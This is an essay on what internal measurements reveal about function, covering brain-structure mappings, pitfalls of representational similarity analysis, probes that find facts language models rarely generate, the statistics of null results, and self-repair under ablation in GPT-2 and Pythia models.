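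*What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* answers yes to Wilkinson and Halligan's question, on the condition that processes map systematically onto brain structures. Activity alone can then support forward inference. Each kind of mapping between function and structure allows different disagreements between behaviour and internal measurements. Disagreements can also arise because some activity is only a by-product, or because an experiment is too small to detect an effect.

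### Four mappings and the disagreements they allow

Activity and behaviour can disagree even in a one-to-one mapping, where each process has its own part and each part performs one process. This is because the measurement function, which relates a process's output to the behavioural score, can give the same score for different outputs. Suppose region 1 performs only process A, and its activity rises from 5 to 8 units when a task gets harder. If people answer every question correctly whenever A's output is above 4, their accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Reaction times or harder questions might reveal the change.

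In a one-to-many mapping, one process involves several parts. *Beyond the Platonic Brain* (Viola, 2020) distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is degeneracy, in which any of several parts can carry out the process without the others. For example, people may read a familiar word either as a whole or letter by letter, using different brain regions. Two people could then read equally well with different patterns of brain activity. Whole-word and letter-by-letter reading could also be counted as two processes that accomplish the same task. As with the strip of auditory cortex, the count depends on the level of description.

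When processing is distributed across parts that have to work together, a voxel-by-voxel search could find nothing even though behaviour has clearly changed. Suppose a process raises activity in 100 voxels, each by half its standard error. No single voxel shows a convincing change, but if the errors are independent, the total rises by five times its own standard error. Viola describes an experiment by Haxby and colleagues in which a program used activity across a wide area of cortex to predict what kind of object people were looking at. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and leaving out the voxels that responded most strongly lowered its accuracy only slightly.

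In a many-to-one mapping, several processes share a part. Suppose a voxel contains one group of neurons for process A and another for process B. In one condition their activity is 8 and 2, and in another it is 2 and 8. Behaviour may differ greatly between the conditions, but the voxel's total activity is 10 in both. This is a realistic worry because a typical voxel three millimetres across contains about 630,000 neurons, according to an estimate cited in De Brigard and Gessell's *The mirage of big-data phrenology*. A finer scan could separate the two groups, but it might not help if the same neurons contribute to different processes depending on the timing of their activity or the strength of their connections.

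A many-to-many mapping allows both kinds of disagreement. Suppose each run of process A adds 3 units of activity to region 1 and 1 unit to region 2. Each run of process B adds 1 unit to region 1 and 3 to region 2, and each run of process C adds 2 units to each region. The behavioural score is the total number of times A and B have run.

| What runs | Region 1 | Region 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
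| A once and B once | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C twice | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A twice | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Compared with running A and B once each, running C twice produces the same activity but a different score, while running A twice produces the same score but different activity.

Degeneracy is the most awkward possibility for forward inference, which depends on each process staying in the same place throughout an experiment.

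### The case against one-to-one mappings in the brain

Viola lists evidence that brain regions and mental processes don't map one-to-one. The insula contributes to controlling movement, feeling disgust and recognising it in others, and noticing new stimuli. Broca's area is active when people plan movements or listen to music as well as when they use language. A one-to-one mapping would make inference much simpler, because researchers could predict a process from activity in its region and the activity from the process.

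Defenders of one-to-one mappings can reply that such regions contain several smaller ones. Researchers have divided the insula into four parts with more specific functions, and Broca's area into two parts, one in a language network and the other in a network that responds to many demanding tasks. Some mappings therefore appear many-to-one only because researchers drew the boundaries between regions too coarsely.

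Another reply is to look for a more abstract description that covers everything a region does. Price and Friston took this approach with part of the left fusiform gyrus, which responds to written words, to the visual features of animals and to combinations of touch and vision. They proposed that its single function is sensorimotor integration. Viola objects that this description would fit almost the whole cortex. It also doesn't help a researcher tell from the region's activity whether someone is reading or looking at animals.

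In 2018, Genon and colleagues proposed using large databases to find such abstract functions. A researcher would choose a region, collect every study in which it was active, and look for one operation behind all the results. For the anterior insula, they suggested "task engagement maintenance". De Brigard and Gessell found about 700 studies of this region in one database, on topics as varied as sustained attention, regret and the motivation to eat.

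One objection to the method is that it assumes researchers already know what counts as a region. In 1940 the anatomist Brockhaus divided the insula into 26 areas based on its cells and fibres, at least eight of them in the anterior part. Tremblay and Dick later asked 159 experts on the neurobiology of language to locate Broca's area, and only half chose the same two parts of the frontal lobe. Different brain atlases can also assign the same activity to different regions. A claim that a mapping is one-to-one therefore depends on how researchers divide both the brain and the mind.

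Mappings can also differ between people. The primary visual cortex of blind people is active when they read Braille, and magnetic stimulation of this area can impair their performance, so the activity contributes to their reading. Viola recounts that Henson defended the assumption of a single normal mapping by arguing that brain imaging would not produce reliable averages if people's brains differed greatly.

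A reliable average effect doesn't show that everyone has it. Suppose activity in a region rises by 2 units in 15 people and not at all in another 5. The average rise is 1.5 units, about 7.5 times its standard error, although a quarter of the people don't show the effect. Viola recommends specifying the population to which a mapping between a brain region and a function applies. For example, one region in the left hemisphere responds to strings of letters in people who can read but not in people who can't.

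Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, are more pessimistic. Vision scientists can describe how perceived brightness increases with physical contrast, and might expect the output of some neural circuit to follow a matching curve. Ozkirli and colleagues argue that robust matches of this kind are usually lacking, and that complexity may make some of them impossible to find. If they are right, a disagreement between brain and behaviour is often to be expected and is weak evidence about the number of processes.

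### Different activity with the same output

With brains, it is tempting to blame disagreements on coarse measurements. Artificial networks show that they can occur even when researchers can measure everything. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions:

y = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, W₁ contains the weights from the input to the hidden units, and W₂ contains the weights from the hidden units to the output y. The hidden activity is W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix Q, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, exactly undoes. Inserting both between the layers gives

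y = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The hidden activity is now QW₁x, but the output is the same for every possible input.

Suppose the original network adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, by copying each into its own hidden unit and summing the units. If Q has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the transformed network's hidden units carry 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and its output is still x₁ + x₂ but depends only on the second unit. A compact network could compute the same sum with one hidden unit that carries 0.64(x₁ + x₂) and an output weight of about 1.56 to restore the scale.

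| Input | Original network, hidden activity | Transformed network, hidden activity | Compact network, hidden activity | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0.64, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.64, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1.28, 0) | 2 |

Removing the first hidden unit would spoil the original network's output but not the transformed network's, which doesn't depend on that unit even though it is active. The networks also differ in the cosine similarity between their activity for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), which is 0 in the original network, 0.95 in the transformed one and 1 in the compact one.

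Researchers often use these similarities to compare systems. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they calculate how similar a system's activity is for every pair of inputs, then check whether another system has the same pattern of similarities. Braun and colleagues show that this comparison can be almost meaningless when the weights are free to vary. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers chose weights that kept its outputs correct while arranging its hidden activity in the shape of an elephant.

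It is just as easy to change a network's behaviour without changing its hidden activity. For example, changing the output weights of the original network from (1, 1) to (1, −1) makes it subtract instead of add.

### What makes the activity reflect the task

In practice, different networks trained on similar tasks often develop similar activity, and the activity of some networks resembles that of brains. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that could explain this similarity. Better performance on new inputs can't explain it, because a network can achieve that with almost any hidden activity. Robustness to input noise can't explain it either, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, so the original, transformed and compact networks all respond to a noisy input in the same way.

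Noise in the weights is different. If an output weight is wrong by 0.1, the output is wrong by 0.1 times the activity of the hidden unit, so high activity makes the error worse. If a weight into a hidden unit is wrong, the error reaches the output multiplied by that unit's output weight, so large output weights also make things worse. When the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the average extra error depends on

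S = sum of squared hidden activities + sum of squared output weights

For the three inputs in the table, S is 4 + 2 = 6 in the original network and 20 + 1 = 21 in the transformed one. In the compact network it is about 4.9, the lowest possible value. This network keeps only the sum of the inputs, so it treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically, as the task does.

Braun and colleagues prove that the networks most robust to noise in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data fully determine. Individual units can still differ between these networks. For example, the compact network is just as robust if its activity is split equally between two units, with 0.45 in each instead of 0.64 in one.

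The proofs apply only to linear networks, but the researchers also tested nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. They rearranged one network's hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how it classified any of the training images. They also altered networks in ways that exactly preserved their outputs, such as duplicating hidden units, rescaling them or adding units that don't affect the output. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks deteriorated faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

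Similar activity in two systems may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared task. To infer function from hidden activity, a researcher needs some reason to think that training or evolution favoured robust solutions. Likewise, a gradual change in the brain's response to a familiar stimulus need not mean that the brain now uses it differently. Neuroscientists have observed such changes in several species, and Braun and colleagues show that they can occur in a network whose output does not change.

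### Functional and representational similarity

When comparing two systems, researchers need to separate what the systems' activity can be used for from how it is arranged. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two sets of activity functionally similar if they contain the same information about the task, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. For example, two networks might recognise cars equally well, but one keeps information about the cars' colour and the other keeps information about their position. Their activity would be functionally similar but not representationally similar.

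How much information the activity contains depends on who is reading it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore use a quantity called usable information:

usable information = uncertainty about the answer without the activity − uncertainty with it

The uncertainty is what remains after the best prediction a chosen type of predictor can make. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two hidden units is active, and all four combinations are equally common. Logistic regression, a linear method, can do no better than give every case a probability of 50 per cent, so the usable information for it is zero. A small nonlinear network can answer every case correctly, so the usable information for that network is one bit.

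Almudévar and Ortega measure functional similarity by stitching. They connect the early layers of network 1 to the later layers of network 2 through a small trained adapter, and divide the accuracy of the combination by that of network 2. If the combination is right 76 per cent of the time and network 2 is right 80 per cent, the score is 0.95. They repeat this with the networks swapped and take the lower score, because one network may have discarded information that the other needs. For representational similarity, they apply a simple transformation to one network's activity and measure how much of the variance in the other's activity it reproduces. They do this in both directions too, and take the lower score.

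One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of a functional similarity above 0.95 also approached 1. But many pairs had high functional similarity and low representational similarity. Functional similarity also depended on the task, and was almost always higher when networks trained to distinguish 100 kinds of object had to sort them into only 20 broader groups.

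In the example of the networks that add two numbers, we can calculate the compact network's activity from the original network's activity, but not the other way round, because the compact network keeps only the sum. The two networks are therefore functionally similar for addition but not representationally similar.

Braun and colleagues report that representational similarity can occur without functional similarity, which seems to contradict this result, but the two groups use "functional" differently. Braun and colleagues compare what networks actually compute, while Almudévar and Ortega ask what suitable later layers could compute from the activity. The networks that add and subtract have identical hidden activity, so they are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense even though their outputs differ. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image-recognition networks, compared only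 networks of the same broad type, and included no transformers.

### Features that dominate activity

Two systems' internal representations must match almost perfectly to guarantee that the systems function alike. A high similarity score may not be enough, because a feature that is essential to behaviour can account for very little of the activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a network trained to report two independent features of its input. The easy feature could be computed by a linear function, while the hard one required a highly nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

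A network's outputs can be equally good for two features even when one feature accounts for most of the variance in its hidden units. Suppose one hidden unit is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. If their output weights are 1 and 3, both features produce outputs of +3 or −3. But the variances of the hidden units are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total. Another network could reproduce 90 per cent of this variance without computing the hard feature.

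RSA can be misleading for the same reason. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance to two main causes. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the activity. Teaching the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another. This spreads the relevant activity over more dimensions and makes it less consistent between networks.

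Intervening on the activity would show whether a feature affects the output, but researchers usually use the same methods that favour dominant features to choose where to intervene. They could confirm that the easy feature matters and still miss the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. In their example, the behaviour shows that the network computes a hard feature, so a researcher who found only the easy one would know that something was missing.

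In a more extreme case, a system can compute with information that ordinary analysis would not find. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them and produces an encrypted answer. Its internal states carry all the information it needs, in a form designed to be unreadable. There is little reason to expect this in brains or trained networks, because the method is too slow for most practical purposes.

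### Similar patterns from differently organised units

Measures such as RSA compare the activity of a whole group of units, so they may not detect which units respond to which inputs. Suppose one unit responds only to the digit 3 and another only to 8, so that their activity is (1, 0) for a 3 and (0, 1) for an 8. Rotating these points by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between the points is unchanged, so RSA gives the same result even though both units now respond to both digits.

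In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in trained networks. They taught networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some an extra objective that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. Both groups of 20 networks were about 98.5 per cent accurate. The researchers then compared each group with ordinary networks.

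| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Centred kernel alignment, a related measure | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units' responses are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first two measures did not differ significantly between the groups, but the last one did. It treats each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the images, and compares the arrangement of these points. The connections also differed, with units that preferred the same digit more strongly linked to one another in one layer of the specialised networks.

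Bertram and colleagues found similar results in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. Small groups of neurons scored almost equally well on most measures whether the researchers chose them from across the range of response types or from a few clusters. The clearest exception was the accuracy of a classifier that identified the stimulus from the neurons' activity. In one set of recordings from the visual cortex, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons came from a few clusters.

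The experiment with digits is good evidence that networks with matching RSA scores can be organised differently, because the researchers changed the organisation directly. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such differences. The networks also behaved differently on heavily blurred images, where the ordinary ones were right 31.8 per cent of the time and the specialised ones 28.2 per cent. Wider behavioural testing therefore revealed a difference that normal accuracy and RSA had not shown.

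### Facts that a language model rarely generates

Internal activity can also contain information that a system's normal output doesn't. For example, the transformed network that adds two numbers outputs only their sum, but subtracting the activity of its second hidden unit from that of the first gives x₁. A linear probe could therefore recover x₁ perfectly from this network, but not from the compact network, which behaves in exactly the same way.

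Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for something similar in language models. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

An external method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while an internal method can also use the model's activations. If an internal method achieves a higher average K than every external method, the researchers say that the model has hidden knowledge.

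They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they generated 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The three external methods were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions to distinguish correct from incorrect answers.

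One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores below come from Gemma 2 9B, one of the models.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
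| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them orders three pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. Ranking them by the probability of "True" orders five pairs correctly, and ranking them by the probe orders all eight correctly.

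The probe had a higher average K than any external method for every model and type of question. Its average advantage over the best external method was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 also improved the models' average accuracy, but only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Much of the information therefore remained inaccessible because the models hardly ever generated the right words.

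Some of the disagreement is between two kinds of behaviour. Asking a model whether an answer was true consistently revealed more than measuring how likely it was to generate that answer, and this accounts for the relatively small gap in Llama. Better questions might reveal more, since Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few of the possible external methods. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples to separate correct from incorrect answers, and the external methods were not. The researchers kept the test facts out of the training, so the probe could not have memorised the answers. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about these facts that the models seldom express, but not that the models use it when they answer.

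## What does a missing effect show?

A probe can recover information that a network never uses, so researchers often test a component by ablating it. Suppose they ablate an attention head in a model that answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, and it still answers 180. There are three possible explanations:

- The head contributes nothing to the answers.
- The head contributes, but the measure is too coarse to show it. If the head matters for one question in 100, a set of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of containing no such question. Accuracy also misses a loss that narrows the right answer's lead without eliminating it.
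- The head contributes, but other components make up for its loss.

Testing more questions helps to distinguish a useless head from one that makes a small contribution. It doesn't reveal compensation, because the damaged model answers as well as before. Detecting compensation takes a different intervention. The same three explanations are possible when a patient performs normally after a stroke.

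### Comparing an effect with a missing one

Researchers often use a null result as half of a comparison. They find a significant effect in one place and none in another, and conclude that the two places differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains the mistake in *the difference*, a 2005 post on his blog. One experiment gives an estimated effect of 25 and another gives 10, each with a standard error of 10. The estimate of 25 is significant (p = 0.012) and the estimate of 10 isn't. But the difference between them is 15, and its standard error is

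√(10² + 10²) = 14.1

The difference is 1.1 times its standard error, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −13 to 43, so the effect that wasn't significant could be the larger one.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If both estimates come from the same people, their errors often rise and fall together and partly cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 6.3, and a difference of 15 becomes significant. Testing the difference directly can therefore confirm a contrast as well as undermine one.

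In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011), Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. They found 78 that compared two effects correctly and 79 that inferred a difference because one effect was significant and the other was not. They thought most of the errors might not have severe implications, but that some contributed substantially to an article's main conclusions.

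### Blank areas on a brain map

A typical brain map colours the voxels whose activity changed significantly and leaves the others blank. The blank regions may also have taken part in the task, and concluding that only the coloured ones did is known as the imager's fallacy. De Hollander, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2014), in *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy*, give the example of a task that significantly activates the motor cortex but not the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain. Signals from deep regions are noisier, so the same change in activity may be significant in the motor cortex but not in the substantia nigra.

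They propose dividing the blank voxels into two groups. A program finds the voxel that only just passed the significance threshold and compares every blank voxel with it. Blank voxels that differ significantly from this comparison voxel are less active. The others are "in limbo", because they are not significantly different from either zero or a voxel that counts as active. In the invented example below, the errors are independent and A is the comparison voxel.

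| Voxel | Estimated change | Standard error | Change divided by its standard error | Difference from A divided by its standard error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 8 | 3.1 | – | Active |
| B | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | In limbo |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | Less active than A |

An ordinary map would leave both B and C blank, although only C provides evidence of a difference from A. Even C may not be completely inactive, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −8 to 8. This is why *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* asks researchers who claim that a region was inactive to report effect sizes and confidence intervals.

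de Hollander and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which two active regions varied slightly in position from person to person. The ordinary map showed small, sharply bounded areas of activity. The new analysis put wide rings around them in limbo, so the sharp boundaries came from the threshold. The method probably understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't correct for the large number of comparisons, and a correction would put more voxels in limbo.

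### How much a null result is worth

The value of a null result depends on how likely the experiment was to detect an effect if there was one. This probability is the experiment's power. The same reasoning that Poldrack applied to active brain regions gives the support for "no effect":

support = P(null result | no effect) / P(null result | effect) = (1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − power)

If a test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and power of 80 per cent, a null result is 4.75 times as likely when there is no effect as when there is one (0.95 / 0.20). With power of 30 per cent, it is only about 1.4 times as likely (0.95 / 0.70). If an effect and no effect were equally probable beforehand, a null result raises the probability of no effect to 83 per cent when power is 80 per cent, but only to 58 per cent when power is 30 per cent.

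Power also depends on the size of the effect. An experiment with a standard error of 10 has about 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 28, but only about 30 per cent power to detect an effect of 14. A null result from this experiment is reasonable evidence against an effect of 28 but almost no evidence against an effect of 14. According to de Hollander and colleagues, brain-imaging studies usually have too little power, which makes many of the blank areas on their maps weak evidence of inactivity.

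### Bayes factors and equivalence tests

Calling a result "null" throws away information. With a standard error of 10, estimates of 0 and 19 are both non-significant, but they have very different implications for whether the true effect is 25 or zero. A Bayes factor takes the actual estimate into account:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the estimate if there is no effect / probability of the estimate if there is an effect

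Assuming normally distributed errors, an estimate of 0 favours no effect over an effect of 25 by about 23 to 1. An estimate of 10 favours no effect by 1.9 to 1. An estimate of 19 favours an effect of 25 by 5 to 1, even though it is not statistically significant on a conventional test.

Researchers seldom know in advance exactly how large an effect would be, so they usually average over a range of possible sizes, and their choice of range affects the result. Suppose the estimate is 10 and they model the possible effects with a normal distribution centred on zero. The Bayes factor favours no effect by 1.5 to 1 if the distribution's standard deviation is 20, but by 6 to 1 if it is 100, because the wider distribution puts much of its probability on effects so large that they would be unlikely to produce an estimate of 10. A researcher could therefore make "no effect" look well supported by comparing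 it with an implausible alternative.

A researcher can instead use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the chosen limits. In the table, the limits are −15 and 15.

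| Estimate | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | Yes | 9 to 41 | There is an effect, possibly a large one |
| 10 | 10 | No | −6 to 26 | The data are inconclusive |
| 2 | 4 | No | −5 to 9 | Any effect is negligible |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | 2 to 8 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |

A conventional test would treat the second and third rows alike, but only the third supports the claim that nothing important changed. Researchers should justify the limits and set them before seeing the data, since wide enough limits would make almost any effect "negligible". For an ablation, a sensible limit might be the change caused by ablating randomly chosen components.

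### Two components, either of which is enough

Even a perfectly precise null result doesn't show that a component has no function. If X and Y can each produce a behaviour alone, and Z has nothing to do with it, then removing any one of the three leaves the behaviour unchanged.

| Components removed | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Intact |
| X | Intact |
| Y | Intact |
| Z | Intact |
| X and Z | Intact |
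| X and Y | Lost |

Removing any one of the three components gives the same result. Only removing X and Y together shows that they matter. The same difficulty arises with Chater's fruit pickers, who use the left hand when the right is injured, and with degeneracy in the brain.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If three heads can each do a job alone, testing pairs will not reveal them.

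The table doesn't show how X and Y are organised. Both might work all the time, or Y might stay idle until X fails. Recordings from the intact system could help to distinguish these arrangements, since an idle Y would show no relevant activity. But an idle Y would look just like Z in those recordings.

### Self-repair in language models

Kevin Wang and colleagues found a case of redundancy when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and make the model more likely to output it. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, called backup name movers, replaced much of their effect. Heads that normally make the right name less likely also had a weaker effect after the ablation.

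In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger model, and called it the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward layers reduce support for the model's leading answer. The same year, Callum McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. If an ablation reduces the model's support for a token, this head suppresses the token less, which restores some of the lost support.

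Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda examined self-repair more systematically in 2024. They attributed some of it to individual hidden units that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They attributed some to normalisation, in which the model rescales its vector before calculating next-token probabilities. If damage makes the vector smaller, the rescaling enlarges what remains. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

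The compensation in GPT-2 small can be nearly complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's average lead is 2.57 logits in the intact model, and that ablating all three name movers changes it by only 0.28. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a lead of 2.57 makes one name about 13 times as probable as another. Ablating the name movers together with the eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations added together.

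### Finding a backup that looks irrelevant

A backup is hard to find with ordinary methods because it may do very little until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that, in some networks, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have identical activations, the same effect when ablated alone, and the same influence on the output when their activity changes slightly, so no score based only on these measurements can tell them apart.

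Their solution, conditional co-ablation, is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary components:

score = effect of removing the candidate after the primary components are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the example above, with X as the primary component, removing Y has no effect at first but destroys the behaviour once X is gone, so Y scores 1 − 0 = 1. Z scores 0 − 0 = 0. A component that matters equally in both conditions also scores 0. The subtraction therefore picks out components that become more important after the primary component is removed, whether or not they were important before. Researchers don't have to test every combination, because they need only two ablations for each candidate and two reference runs.

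Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Method of ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.67 |
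| Ablating each head only after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Conditional score | 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, about 8 of the 133 other heads rank above a backup head. With single ablation, about 53 do.

The researchers tested whether any serious damage would produce the same ranking. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that most resembled the name movers in depth and in the effects of removing them. When they used the 16 best-matching sets in place of the name movers, the AUC averaged only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. The right name's lead also fell sharply when the researchers prevented the heads that the method identified from changing their output after the ablation, so those heads do carry out the repair.

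The method requires researchers to know the primary components already. In a model with an unfamiliar mechanism, ablating either the primary head or its backup alone may have no effect, so researchers would have nothing to condition on. The best evidence also comes from one unusually well-studied mechanism, but Gong and colleagues tested eight other models and found that the components they added to an incomplete explanation always worked better than randomly chosen ones.

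### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is a response already present in the intact model and proportional to the disturbance. Words such as "backup" and "repair" suggest instead that a component takes on a new function when another fails. An ablation measures the response at only one level of disturbance, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one whose response changes gradually with the disturbance.

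They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two hidden units accounted for about half of the verdict. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. The researchers could therefore set these core units to any value between their activations for the two statements, or beyond them. They expressed each setting as a dose:

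λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they insert, Δ is the twin's activation minus the current statement's, and m is the midpoint between the two activations. Suppose a core unit's activation is 5 for a true statement and 1 for its false twin, so m = 3 and Δ = −4. Suppose also that a later unit adds −2λ to the model's support for the right answer.

| Value inserted | Source of the value | Dose | Later unit's contribution |
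|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The current statement | +1 | −2 |
| 3.4 | The average over many texts | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | The midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The false twin | −1 | +2 |
| 0 | Zero ablation | −1.5 | +3 |

In the intact model, the later unit opposes the right answer by 2 units. This opposition weakens as the core signal weakens, and if the signal reverses, the later unit supports the right answer. The later unit follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only the intact and ablated models might think it had switched on to repair the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

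Of the 81 later units and combinations of units tested, 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. A straight line fitted to doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the responses at −0.5 and +0.5 with a typical error of 9 per cent of a unit's range, which is good evidence against an abrupt switch in those units. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

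The result supports a gradual response more strongly than a single explanation for self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs favoured or opposed words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. They confirmed a straight-line response only for doses between −1 and +1, and the response levelled off at extreme doses, so the zero-ablation row in the invented example is an extrapolation. They also accept that an ablation could switch on a component that was inactive in the intact model.

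This leaves both 2026 accounts possible. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup is possible, but not that the known backup heads are perfectly dormant. A counterweight can also get a high conditional score if its influence is weak in the intact model and strong after the damage. Measuring the known backups at many small doses of damage would distinguish the accounts. A dormant backup would stay unchanged until the damage reached some level, while a standing response would change from the start.

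### How much of the damage reaches the output

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on the same name-completion task into its parts:

harm = deficit − released suppression − backup response − effect of normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution that the damaged heads have lost, and the harm is the fall in the right name's lead. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that had been suppressing the right name contributed 0.32 logits of this by suppressing it less. The rest of the network contributed 0.51, and normalisation about 0.14. We would expect the weaker suppression from Ahmad and colleagues' account, because those heads were already suppressing the name before the damage.

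Gupta and colleagues then compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. They also prevented repair by holding the responding heads at their outputs from the undamaged model. The table gives results, in logits, for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Deficit | Harm with normal repair | Harm with backup heads held fixed | Harm with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
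|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model lost a substantial contribution from the ablated heads but performed slightly better. Anyone who looked only at its output would have concluded that those heads didn't matter. In the large model, about two-thirds of the deficit reached the output. The backups still helped, since holding them fixed increased the harm by 0.30 logits.

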